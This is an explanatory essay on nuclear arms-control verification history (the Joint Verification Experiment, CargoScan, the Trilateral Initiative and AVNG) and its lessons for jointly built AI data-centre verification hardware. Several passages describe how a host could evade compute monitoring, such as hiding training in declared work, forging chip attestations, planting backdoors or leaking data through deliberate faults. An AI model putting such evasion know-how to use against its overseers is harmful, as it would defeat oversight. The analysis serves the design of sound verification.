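Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with the dispute. At a summit that December, the two governments agreed to try out their methods on real explosions, in a project called the Joint Verification Experiment. They signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, both teams were to bring their own monitoring equipment to both explosions. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan,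 on 14 September, nine months after the summit.

The two sides set the rules and held the event jointly, but each brought and installed its own instruments, and so trusted its own readings. Nobody had to authenticate a foreign device, and the host worried mainly about what the visitors might learn while they were there.

A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), issued on the day of the Soviet explosion, said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive. The experiments also supported seismic measurement, the method Washington wanted to replace. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic waves to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the measurements made on site. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, or a range of 88 to 145 kilotons. Because both sides had measured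 the explosion at Semipalatinsk, it also helped calibrate seismic estimates for the rock there. Lamb expected that proper calibration of the Soviet site would reduce the seismic uncertainty from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.3.

### The treaties that followed

The experiment achieved what the governments wanted, and on 1 June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols to the 1974 treaty and to a companion treaty on explosions for civil engineering. The US Senate approved both unanimously in September, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December.

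The protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), as amended, kept the principle that each side brings its own equipment. The inspecting side could measure any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons by putting its own cables in a separate hole nearby, taking seismic measurements, or both. It could also inspect the site of tests above 35 kilotons. The text names the airports where the equipment would arrive. If a country held too few large tests in a year, the other could measure some of its smaller ones, which would keep its inspectors in practice.

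The United States never got to use these rights on a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union held its last one on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect.

Van der Vink and Paine doubt that measurement was the real obstacle. They argue that American administrations that wanted to keep testing used the uncertainties to justify delaying ratification, because it would have led to talks about banning tests altogether. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported a ban, but the seismic result fits their account. If they are right, the experiment gave two governments that had already decided to agree a respectable way to do it, and it might have achieved little five years earlier.

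Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result of the Joint Verification Experiment was getting to know American nuclear physicists, more than any progress on monitoring methods. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both Russians and Americans say the cooperation between their weapons laboratories began with this project. The people who later designed an instrument together might never have met without it.

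### An American X-ray machine at a Soviet gate

CargoScan was an American machine, though it is sometimes remembered as a joint American-Soviet one. The 1987 INF Treaty, under which the two countries gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, let each country station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. The United States installed CargoScan at the gate so that its inspectors could X-ray missiles leaving the plant in their canisters.

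After the machine was installed, the two sides still argued over operating procedures, and in March 1990 the Soviets drove several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments then agreed on the procedures, and scanning went ahead. An X-ray machine can show more of a missile than an inspector needs to see, so the host had good reason to argue about where and when the inspectors could switch it on.

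The Soviet Union accepted this foreign machine because a treaty in force gave the Americans the right to look inside the canisters. It also had its own inspectors outside an American plant in Utah, and refusing for long would have put their presence there at risk.

### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had far more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they needed for weapons. In 1993 the United States placed 10 tonnes of enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards, but it could withdraw them at any time. Much of the remaining surplus was still in weapon parts, which ordinary inspectors may not examine. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the two countries and the IAEA worked on a way to put such material under permanent IAEA inspection.

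Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, describes how the parties decided what inspectors should try to prove. He ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout. They considered four levels:

| Level | What the inspectors would verify | Why the parties accepted or rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only material in unclassified form | Existing arrangements already covered it |
| 2 | Material in classified form, without showing that it came from a warhead | Difficult but achievable, so they chose it |
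| 3 | That an object is a warhead or a particular part of one | Much greater security concerns, and templates that would be hard to authenticate |
| 4 | The whole process, starting with removal from the missile | An extension of level 3 |

Choosing level 2 avoided the initialisation problem, because nobody had to show that the first object was a real warhead. But the inspectors could then confirm only that a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium had gone into storage, not that any weapon had been dismantled.

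The parties also needed to decide how many containers to measure. They assumed that losing about 1% of the stock could matter strategically, though they never formally adopted the figure. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the host has emptied 10. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the empty containers, the inspectors must measure about 258 chosen at random, assuming that the instrument never passes an empty one. Because measuring that many with a large and delicate machine is a lot of work, the experts also looked at simple radiation probes that could show whether a container had stayed in its place.

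The experts first looked for a detector that could make all the necessary measurements without being able to pick up any secrets. They found none, so they decided to put ordinary safeguards detectors behind an information barrier. The inspectors would learn whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the plutonium exceeded a minimum mass. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, an October 2001 paper by Langner, Hsue and colleagues from the United States, Russia and the IAEA, still gave no figure for the minimum mass. They expected it to differ from one store to another. The instrument that Russia eventually built used a minimum of 2 kg.

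### Why the mass test needs two detectors

The instrument was called AVNG, short for "attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays". Like the UK–Norway device, it had a germanium detector to find the isotope ratio, but it also had a neutron detector to find the mass.

Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split of their own accord and give off several neutrons at once. By looking for these bursts, the neutron detector can estimate the mass of plutonium-240, $m_{240}$. To get the total mass of plutonium $M$, the software also needs the fraction of it that is plutonium-240, $f_{240}$, which comes from the gamma rays:

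$$M = \frac{m_{240}}{f_{240}}$$

One of the test sources used in Russia shows why both are necessary. It contained 1 kg of plutonium, including 172 grams (17.2%) of plutonium-240. If the software had assumed the 6.6% found in the weapons-grade sources, it would have calculated a total plutonium mass of 2.6 kg, and the source would have wrongly passed the test for at least 2 kg.

The instrument therefore had to hold two secrets in its memory at once. The specification called for both detectors to collect data at the same time so that the secrets would stay in memory as briefly as possible. It also ruled out hard drives. If anyone tried to get into the machine during a secret measurement, a separate device called the "security watchdog" would cut the power, erasing the data.

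Inspectors also wanted to see the instrument working with all its data displayed, so the designers gave it an open mode for unclassified plutonium. Grooves cut into the container signalled that the machine could use this mode. Because such grooves would make an ideal hidden switch, the specification separated the security system from the measuring equipment, so that the computers analysing the data could not detect which mode was in use.

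American engineers had already built two prototypes to test these ideas. They demonstrated the first at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the second, on a classified plutonium item, to a Russian delegation in the summer of 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the Russians chose a sample for remeasurement at the second event and were invited to examine the equipment up close. Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see what was going wrong. They suggested giving the host private access to error codes. That would make repairs easier, but the inspectors would have to be sure that the host could only read the codes and not change anything.

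### An American contract for a Russian instrument

On 30 November 2001, in Vienna, the two sides signed the order for Russia to build AVNG. VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it. All three parties took part in the initial design, and the United States paid for the final system (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*).

| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Properties to measure and general specification | American, Russian and IAEA experts |
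| Earlier prototypes | American laboratories |
| Funding for AVNG | United States |
| Construction, including the information barrier | VNIIEF, with support from Los Alamos and Livermore |
| Plutonium test sources | Russia, under a separate order |
| Operation during the final demonstration | VNIIEF, with Americans following from another area |

The Russians departed from the American prototypes by relying more on software to control access to information and by putting the equipment in a shielded room instead of shielded boxes. The information barriers were still broadly similar. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, thinks this was less because of cooperation than because both countries were protecting the same kind of information. If he is right, rivals with similar secrets may produce compatible designs even without much contact.

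Luke, who worked on the project at Livermore, says it was possible partly because the task was narrow and everyone agreed at the outset to treat the measurements as secret. Russia therefore never had to explain to the Americans exactly what was sensitive and why, which would itself have given away secrets. In the early years the engineers met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and could email each other freely, but Luke's biggest lesson is that they should have talked more.

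He also thinks the project took much too long. Experts from the three parties began meeting in December 1997. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Mayo, Smith and Luke, 2005) reported that construction was nearly finished, but VNIIEF didn't demonstrate the complete system until four years later. People left and their replacements had to catch up. Luke adds that the engineers also had no control over budgets or policymakers. The project took more than 11 years in all, while Britain and Norway took about five to get from their first meetings to measuring plutonium.

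### Three days in Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated AVNG in June 2009. The machine and the plutonium were in a secure area that the American observers could not enter. In the morning, the Russians took the measurements and filmed the process while the Americans sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, connected by telephone. In the afternoon, the Americans watched the video with Russian experts available to answer questions.

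The American observers wanted to know that the video was genuine. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke et al., 2010) describes how the two sides arranged this. Each morning the Americans handed over an object nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and noted the time. At one point they chose which plutonium source the Russians would measure next.

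This is a cheap and rather clever way to check a video when the host won't let anyone into the room. It shows that the Russians filmed the events that day in response to the Americans' requests, but not what was inside the machine.

VNIIEF had four plutonium sources, plus an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium:

| Source | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Plutonium | Tests it should pass | Times measured |
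|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, weapons-grade | 0.07 | 1 kg | Presence, ratio | 2 |
| Large, weapons-grade | 0.07 | 3.5 kg | All three | 1 |
| Small, not weapons-grade | 0.25 | 1 kg | Presence | 3 |
| Borderline | 0.10 | 2 kg | On both thresholds | 0 |
| Imitator | None | None | None | 1 |

The lights showed the correct result every time. The operators also opened a door during a secret measurement, cut the power and pressed the emergency stop, and each time the system shut down as designed.

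The day-by-day account does not mention the borderline source, which would have been the most interesting one to measure. Every item it lists was far from the thresholds, so the demonstration provides little evidence about wrong results near the thresholds, which two distrustful governments would be most likely to argue about. The Russians also made only one measurement in secure mode, using a known source whose container they had altered by filling in the grooves, whereas the American prototype had measured a classified item.

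Luke admits that testing with known plutonium was not an ideal way to authenticate the instrument. Russians had made the sources, built the machine, operated it and filmed it. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), written jointly by American and Russian engineers, describes other safeguards in the design. But a final demonstration that the inspectors watch from another building resembles the 2009 exercise in Norway, where the players assumed the equipment could be trusted.

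It would be unfair to expect more of this event, because it was held partly to complete a contract, and a contractor usually wants its customer to be satisfied. That relationship is also the main reason to be cautious about Luke's conclusion that adversaries can design a measuring system together. Russia was a rival of the United States, but in this project it was also a paid supplier, and there was no prospect of an inspection that it might want to cheat. The engineers could cooperate on the specification and the physics, but nobody found out whether the Americans would have accepted the machine's green light on a real Russian weapon part.

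### "Call it a success, and walk away"

By November 2001, according to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to settling a model agreement for inspections. They had largely worked out how the IAEA would begin inspecting a storage facility at Mayak in Russia and another at the Savannah River site in South Carolina. Less than a year later, they closed the initiative and announced that it had succeeded. Each country was left to make its own agreement with the agency, and neither did.

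Shea blames politics more than technology for the initiative's end. The initiative was part of the disarmament programme that the 2000 NPT review conference had adopted, and the new Bush administration did not support that programme. Vladimir Putin's government was also less enthusiastic than Boris Yeltsin's had been. In a later conference abstract, Shea writes that the incoming administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away."

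A competing agreement had already drawn some attention away from the Trilateral Initiative. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed that each would dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus weapons plutonium, mostly by turning it into reactor fuel. A different American team negotiated this agreement, and the IAEA heard of it only when the talks were almost over. The agreement did not provide for monitoring plutonium that was still in classified form, which was the purpose of the Trilateral Initiative.

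The technical work was less finished than the closing announcement suggested. The joint working group reported in 2002 that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent inspections. VNIIEF had then been under contract for less than a year, and its instrument did not work as a complete system until 2009. Shea himself later wrote that significant practical issues remained and that "highly arcane technical differences" between the two countries had slowed the work. Friendlier presidents might well have signed an agreement and then waited several years for usable equipment.

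The engineers carried on after the initiative ended and demonstrated AVNG to an American and Russian audience in 2009. Rockwood and Shea (2015) argue in *The Legacy of the Trilateral Initiative* that the initiative's model agreement could still serve as a basis for agreements between the IAEA and weapon states.

### Contacts with China

American work with China's nuclear laboratories has been much more limited. In the mid-1990s, laboratories in the two countries began cooperating on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a demonstration near Beijing. The programme collapsed the following year, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

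Both governments had approved the exchanges, but once American politicians suspected espionage, any contact between weapons scientists looked dangerous. The programme ended even though its subject, guarding nuclear material, was relatively harmless. A joint project on something more sensitive would be even easier to attack politically.

Britain's AWE had its own exchange with China's weapons laboratory at Mianyang around 2014, but little about it is public. Individual scientists have also kept in touch, as Marleau's talk in Beijing and Yan's survey with Glaser show. Such contacts help the two sides use the same terms, but they involve much less cooperation than sharing a circuit diagram would.

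### Why rivals usually brought their own

| Case | What the rivals agreed on | Whose equipment | What politics did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Two explosions and the rules for measuring them | Each side's own | A thaw made it possible, and the treaties entered into force |
| CargoScan | Rights and operating procedures | American | A treaty in force kept it running after a dispute |
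| AVNG | Properties to measure and a specification | Russian, with American money | New governments dropped the inspections before it was built |
| US–Chinese laboratory programme | A demonstration of how to protect material | No jointly designed instrument | Spying allegations ended it |

Adversaries have most readily accepted inspection when each could use its own equipment, or when a treaty gave one side the right to install its own. This let them avoid the hardest part of joint design, which is persuading the inspector to trust an instrument that the host has controlled. It also saved time, because most of the equipment already existed.

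Joint design still makes sense when a measurement could reveal secrets. Each side can bring its own instrument to measure a shock wave in rock because the result is not very secret, but nobody would let a rival bring its own gamma-ray detector to a warhead and take the spectrum home. The United States and Russia turned to a common specification for AVNG because simpler arrangements would not work on weapon parts. Even then, Luke assumes that the host will supply the equipment, since its buildings have safety and security rules unrelated to the treaty. So far, rivals have designed equipment jointly by agreeing on what it should do and then letting one side build it.

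The effect of politics is clearer than the effect of any design choice. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo point out in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the 1991 START treaty had elaborate verification rules, its 2002 successor had none, and New START in 2010 had strict ones again. Changes in technology don't explain this pattern. The Joint Verification Experiment was quick enough to finish while Reagan and Gorbachev were both in office and wanted a result. AVNG needed more than a decade of steady political interest, and two elections ended that interest.

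McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, calls the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim", but sees no reason to assume they will stay that way. In 2013 Russian and American officials celebrated the 25th anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment together in Nevada, but neither government marked the 30th in 2018. Instead, weapons scientists in the Russian city of Snezhinsk wrote to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, with greetings for their American colleagues. Skills fade the longer governments wait to resume cooperation, and an engineer who was 40 when the AVNG talks began in 1997 would now be about 69.

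## AI verification hardware: existing prototypes and the case for joint development

American and Soviet scientists measured two nuclear explosions within nine months of a summit, partly because they already had most of the equipment. If the United States and China agreed now to inspect each other's AI data centres, they would have almost nothing ready to install. In 2026 the hardware engineering firm Amodo and the start-up Lucid Computing were each working on prototypes for at most one rack of AI chips.

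### Repeating a sample of the work

Amodo is building its pilot on a rack of H200s, AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists some claims a host might want to prove: that its chips are running only finished models, that a model has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. The pilot combines network taps with recomputation, which means rerunning some of the work on another computer to check that the results match.

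In general terms, a tap on the cable records a hash of everything that enters and leaves the rack, so the host cannot rewrite the record later. The inspector then picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the host gives the model and the original question to a secure computer, which generates the answer again. If the host had secretly used the chips for something else and sent out the results, the traffic would include data that the declared model could not have produced.

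Unfortunately, two computers can get slightly different answers even if nobody has tampered with them, because they round numbers and may add them in a different order. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then adds the second 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets a total of 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. AI chips add enormous quantities of numbers, and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word in a model's answer.

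The pilot uses a method called DiFR, from a 2025 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, to deal with this. A language model gives each possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$. In the simplest version, the computer adds a random number $g_i$ to each score and picks the word with the highest total:

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + g_i)$$

If both computers generate their random numbers from the same starting value, every $g_i$ is identical and only the scores can differ. Suppose "cat" scores 2.00 and gets a random number of 0.30, while "dog" scores 1.90 and gets 0.50, so "dog" wins by 2.40 to 2.30. A rounding error of a thousandth would not change that, but a different model that scored "dog" at 1.75 would choose "cat". One mismatch is weak evidence of a different model, but an inspector can compare thousands of words.

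Amodo's article gives no measurements from the pilot. The company has also worked on separate parts, including a first test of memory wiping, which is meant to stop a host from keeping hidden data or programs on its machines.

*Fides*, an anonymous open-source project, imitates part of such a system in software. In its demonstration, a device hides one training step in work it has declared as ordinary use. Spot checks have about a 46% chance of catching it in each reporting period, and a better than 99.7% chance over ten periods. But *Fides* simulates the chips' activity, and its test for telling training from ordinary use is not built to resist a clever cheat. The result confirms the well-understood arithmetic of repeated sampling, but it is weak evidence about real data centres.

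### Sixteen chips and an independent attacker

Lucid is setting up its test bed at a government-funded research institute in Europe. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with two servers, each holding eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. It will check three kinds of claim, and the institute's own security team will try to defeat the checks:

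| Claim | Evidence | An attack that would threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | An identity fixed in each server's hardware, which auditors match to a physical location | Replacing the memory that holds the server's basic software |
| What the chips are doing | A signed list of jobs, compared with power and network readings | Faking the power readings or hiding a network route |
| Which model they are running | A signed statement from a protected area inside the processors | Forging the statement |

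An added chip starts up before the rest of the server, checks the other components' software and signs the power readings. A programmable network card monitors and limits the traffic. Another computer in the cluster then compares this evidence with the job list and issues a receipt. The system never keeps a full copy of the traffic, so the inspector would learn whether the evidence matched the claim without seeing customers' data.

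The project's best feature is that Lucid doesn't control the attacks. The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and they have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Having a security team try to break the design is a much better test than the pretended authentication in Norway, although a research institute's team has fewer resources than a national intelligence service.

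Lucid had no results to report because the 18-month project was only starting. One of its targets is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. An error of that size equals the work of 1.6 chips in a group of 16, but 10,000 chips in a group of 100,000, which could hide a substantial training run. Errors on different servers would partly cancel out if they were independent, but a mistake in the formula that converts power use to computing would push every estimate in the same direction.

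The claim about the model also depends on processors that sign statements about themselves. A Chinese inspector at an American data centre would have to rely on a signature from an American company's chip. Lucid uses several layers of evidence to avoid depending on any one source of trust, but it says the system is some way short of "treaty-grade". It says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and assuring their installation. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips need 12,500 sets of equipment. An inspector who spent an hour on each would need more than six years of full-time work.

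Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment of progress across the field, which found that the algorithms have advanced a lot but that the security of the recomputing machines, the installation of taps, physical security and reporting are all "not on track". Nobody had begun an organised effort to defeat recomputation. The nuclear engineers faced mostly the same problems, since they had a sound method of measurement but doubts about the equipment and the facility housing it.

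Researchers without a data centre can apply to Lucid Computing's *Lab Access Program* for free use of a cabinet at a second Lucid site, in Sunnyvale, California. They must publish what they find, and the program does not guarantee them any AI chips.

### Nobody from the other side

No public project appears to have American and Chinese engineers, or any two rival governments, building AI verification hardware together. Amodo and Lucid name no Chinese partner. Lucid's project has some government involvement through its European host, but only from one friendly government.

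Rivals have not built AI verification hardware together, even though their scientists already collaborate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China has been the United States' largest foreign research partner since 2017. Western and Chinese academics at an unofficial dialogue in Venice also named verification as a subject they could work on together.

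Some people in the field want to put such contacts to more practical use. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, writes that researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum working system and are planning diplomatic and scientific "bridges" alongside it. Agreeing on the system before the bridges are in place is a little worrying, because the later Chinese engineers join, the more of the design they will have to accept or reject as it stands.

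### Why verification might be safer to share than other AI research

Bucknall and colleagues make the most careful case for working with a rival. They ask whether joint research would advance dangerous AI abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They compare four areas of AI safety research and conclude that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than testing models or building common infrastructure.

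They reason that verification mostly confirms something the host has already claimed. A method for proving how much computing a training run used doesn't make the next model better. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is far more delicate, because the testers may have to share what they know about biological weapons.

They also think that both sides are more likely to use a system they developed together, especially if they cooperate on the lowest layers of hardware and software. As an encouraging precedent, they point to the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

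The paper acknowledges that engineers who design a device to sit beside a chip may need to know a great deal about the chip, and that inspectors may learn how a data centre protects itself. A partner could also insert a backdoor that makes a cheating data centre appear honest. To guard against this, it suggests publishing the designs and paying generous rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Publishing the software and drawings is a good idea, though it can't show what is inside a finished chip. Rewards would work better with independent researchers than with governments. An intelligence service that found a way to defeat every inspection would gain far more by keeping it secret than by collecting a few million dollars. All 22 of the paper's authors work at Western institutions, so Beijing might rank the risks differently.

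In an earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is more optimistic about whether a system could work at all. He reviewed the history of nuclear inspections and found that the strongest systems had detected every known attempt at a serious violation. He concludes that, with preparation, the secrecy, cost and legal problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators solved.

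That record is reassuring, but Baker counts at most a few attempts to cheat each system. Catching three cheats out of three would still be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and a cheat who was never caught would not appear in the record. The systems he studied also relied mainly on counting missiles, accounting for material and watching from a distance. They show that rivals can verify an agreement, but not that they can build a complicated electronic device together.

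Baker's more useful lesson is to start small, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they moved on to long-range ones, and IAEA inspections began with research reactors. He therefore recommends an incomplete system for AI, with the legal powers to expand it quickly if governments later want to. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report with contributors from nuclear non-proliferation and AI, likewise argues that early research can reduce the costs and security concerns that might otherwise stop an agreement.

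Critics reply that the technical problems engineers are working on are easier than the political ones. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to a plan for a US–Chinese slowdown that would require declarations and new equipment for about 99% of the world's AI computing. He argues that a so-called trustless system still requires trust in the declarations, the hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. He adds that monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power change.

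The nuclear record supports his second point, since politics ended the inspections that AVNG was meant for. This is a reason to doubt that verification would be enough, but few of its supporters claim that it would. A government that wants an agreement will still need some way to check compliance, and it need not rely on hardware alone. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware as one of four methods, along with human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, and protection for whistleblowers.

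### How data centres differ from warheads

Most of the nuclear lessons depend on conditions that AI shares only in part:

| | Nuclear warheads | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Each weapon state makes its own | A few companies, mostly in the United States and friendly countries, supply most advanced chips |
| Secrets | Weapon designs | Model weights, code and customers' data |
| Owners of the site | Governments, sometimes through contractors | Mostly private companies |
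| Claim to be checked | A treaty or a draft sometimes defined it | No agreement defines it yet |
| Life of the inspected object | Decades | A few years |
| Legal limits on sharing | The NPT and national secrecy laws | Export controls and trade secrets, with no equivalent of the NPT |

The concentration of suppliers helps inspectors count chips, because nearly all of the most advanced ones pass through a handful of factories. It also gives one side a great advantage. Russia built its own warheads, but a Chinese data centre might use American-designed chips, and China would have good reason to suspect any monitoring feature built into them. Devices attached to the outside avoid only some of this suspicion, because they contain chips too.

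A leak could do more immediate damage in an AI inspection than in a warhead inspection. Somebody who learns the isotope ratio of a warhead's plutonium still has to build a warhead, but somebody who copies a model's weights can run the model the same day on suitable computers. The weights may have both military and commercial value, so the host has to satisfy both its military and a company worried about its competitors.

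Private ownership adds another party to the negotiations. A government can sign an agreement, but a company runs the data center, has promised its customers privacy and loses money whenever an inspector stops a server. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects companies and politicians to accept equipment that costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. For a $300,000 server, for example, the 1% limit leaves $3,000 for the devices, their installation and the computers that repeat the work.

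The lack of a treaty affects the design most directly. Amodo says some tools can check several rules while others are tied to a single claim, and it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most. Lucid asks for the same guidance. A tap that is good at showing a rack was not used for training might be useless for showing what people used an approved model for. Britain and Norway warned about designing equipment before anyone had agreed on the inspection, and AI engineers have even less information to design from.

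They are also short of time. The UK–Norway device took about nine years, and nine years before the H100 went on sale in 2022, Nvidia's chips had no circuits designed specially for AI. Lucid's project will probably end in 2028, when its H100s will be an old model. A joint team should therefore concentrate on what changes slowly, such as the cable leaving a server, the format of the records and the procedure for settling a dispute.

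### Full-scale tests with nothing to hide

Verification equipment is much easier to test jointly for AI than for nuclear weapons, because engineers can use a model that anyone can download. That model uses the same chips, cables and software as a secret one, so it is a much better surrogate than cobalt-60 was for plutonium. An American and a Chinese engineer could look at all the data from the same server and work out together why a test had failed.

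They could also measure how often the inspectors are right, which the nuclear role-plays never did. The organisers might run a cluster for 100 days and secretly train a model during 50 of them. Each night, the inspectors would judge whether the host had cheated. If they caught 45 of the 50 violations and made two false accusations on the 50 honest days, both governments would have a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 4% to discuss.

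American export controls are a legal obstacle to joint development. They cover advanced chips, and researchers may have to check whether they also apply to related software such as encryption. Engineers could make compliance easier by meeting in a third country and using equipment already there, though they would still need permission to share some technical knowledge.

It is less obvious who should play Norway's part. Norway brought capable laboratories, the viewpoint of a country without nuclear weapons, and a willingness to question British assumptions. A European country that hosts a test bed could fill much of the same role for an American design. Singapore is another candidate because it has built its own software for testing AI models and has working relations with both Washington and Beijing.

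But AI verification may not need a third country to stand in for China. The NPT kept Norway away from warheads, but no treaty prevents Chinese engineers from examining a public model on a test server, so they could raise China's objections themselves. A third country would be more useful as a meeting place for the two sides, and as a first test of whether the procedures make sense to people who did not write them.

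### One device, two devices or a neutral builder

In the first possible arrangement, the two sides design one device together. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025, would need something like this. It would enclose an AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checks whether the chip is following agreed rules. The parties could update the rules later, and anyone could inspect the designs.

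Such a device could enforce rules as well as report violations, and conveniently, the checks would move with the chip. But both governments would have to trust the second processor, the enclosure and the factory. They would also have to wait for manufacturers to build and sell the new hardware, while millions of existing chips stayed outside the system.

Cankaya thinks the field should give much less priority to chips that two rivals can both trust. Like Kütt and Glaser, Cankaya points to three decades of nuclear research, and says it failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. "Failed" is slightly too strong, since nobody has tried such a device in a real inspection between rivals.

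The paper proposes a second arrangement, in which each side trusts only its own processors:

1. The inspector's tap computes hashes of everything that crosses the boundary of a group of servers. A glass splitter sends the same hashes to both sides, and the host repeats the calculation to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
2. The host keeps the full data. Later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes at random.
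3. The host puts the matching data into an isolated room in its own building. A computer from each side repeats the work and judges whether it followed the rules.
4. If the two computers agree, they release the verdict. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.

This is an information barrier with two machines inside it. The only working parts that both sides have to trust are simple ones, such as fibre splitters and one-way links, which contain no digital logic and are much easier to examine than a processor. Cankaya and colleagues describe the tap's design in more detail in their earlier paper.

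The Joint Verification Experiment is the natural precedent, but it put far fewer secrets at risk. Cankaya proposes that the host let a rival's computer into a room that contains the host's model weights and rely on the room's walls to keep the data in. The host would need great confidence in the shielding, the wiring and the people who guard them.

Even a well-shielded computer could leak information through deliberate mistakes. If it returns a wrong verdict, the release stops, and the inspector outside learns one bit from the interruption. At one fault a month, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take more than 21 years, and leaking a terabyte of weights would take trillions of faults. The parties could therefore tolerate a few faults a year, provided they agree on the limit beforehand.

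Accidental faults may be the bigger problem. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. If they check two million and one in a million fails by accident, they will get two false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. Treating every alarm as cheating will wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all could let real cheating go unnoticed. The paper calls for an agreed series of investigations, each revealing a little more than the last, but does not specify the details.

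Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. An article in Lawfare, an American national security publication, explains that a host can prove it ran the agreed code on its private data without revealing the data. Cankaya would switch to such proofs if they become practical for this purpose. They would remove the need for a rival's computer next to the weights, but the inspector would still need the taps to confirm that the host had submitted its real workload.

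In the third arrangement, a neutral party builds the device, much as the IAEA decides for itself which instruments its inspectors may use. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the agency's tools relates to AI. However, an AI agency would take years to set up, and a company in a neutral country would have to buy its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

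Neutrality is also hard to prove. In 2020, The Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world. Any government aware of this will want to take a neutral builder's device apart, and will face the same authentication problems as with a rival's device. A neutral party could still help by storing spare equipment, hosting tests and giving an opinion when the two sides' computers give different results.

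These arrangements can be combined. The case for joint design is strongest for the parts that both sides must share even if each brings its own computer: the claim, the record format, the splitters, the room and the rules for investigating a fault. Most of these contain no chips, so neither side can easily hide a switch in them. If each side built its own processors, they would avoid the part of joint development with the weakest record.

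### A letter and a dialogue

Political interest in this hardware grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Over 1,300 people signed it, according to an August report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Inspectors would have to enter these companies' data centres, and the letter suggests that at least some employees would welcome them.

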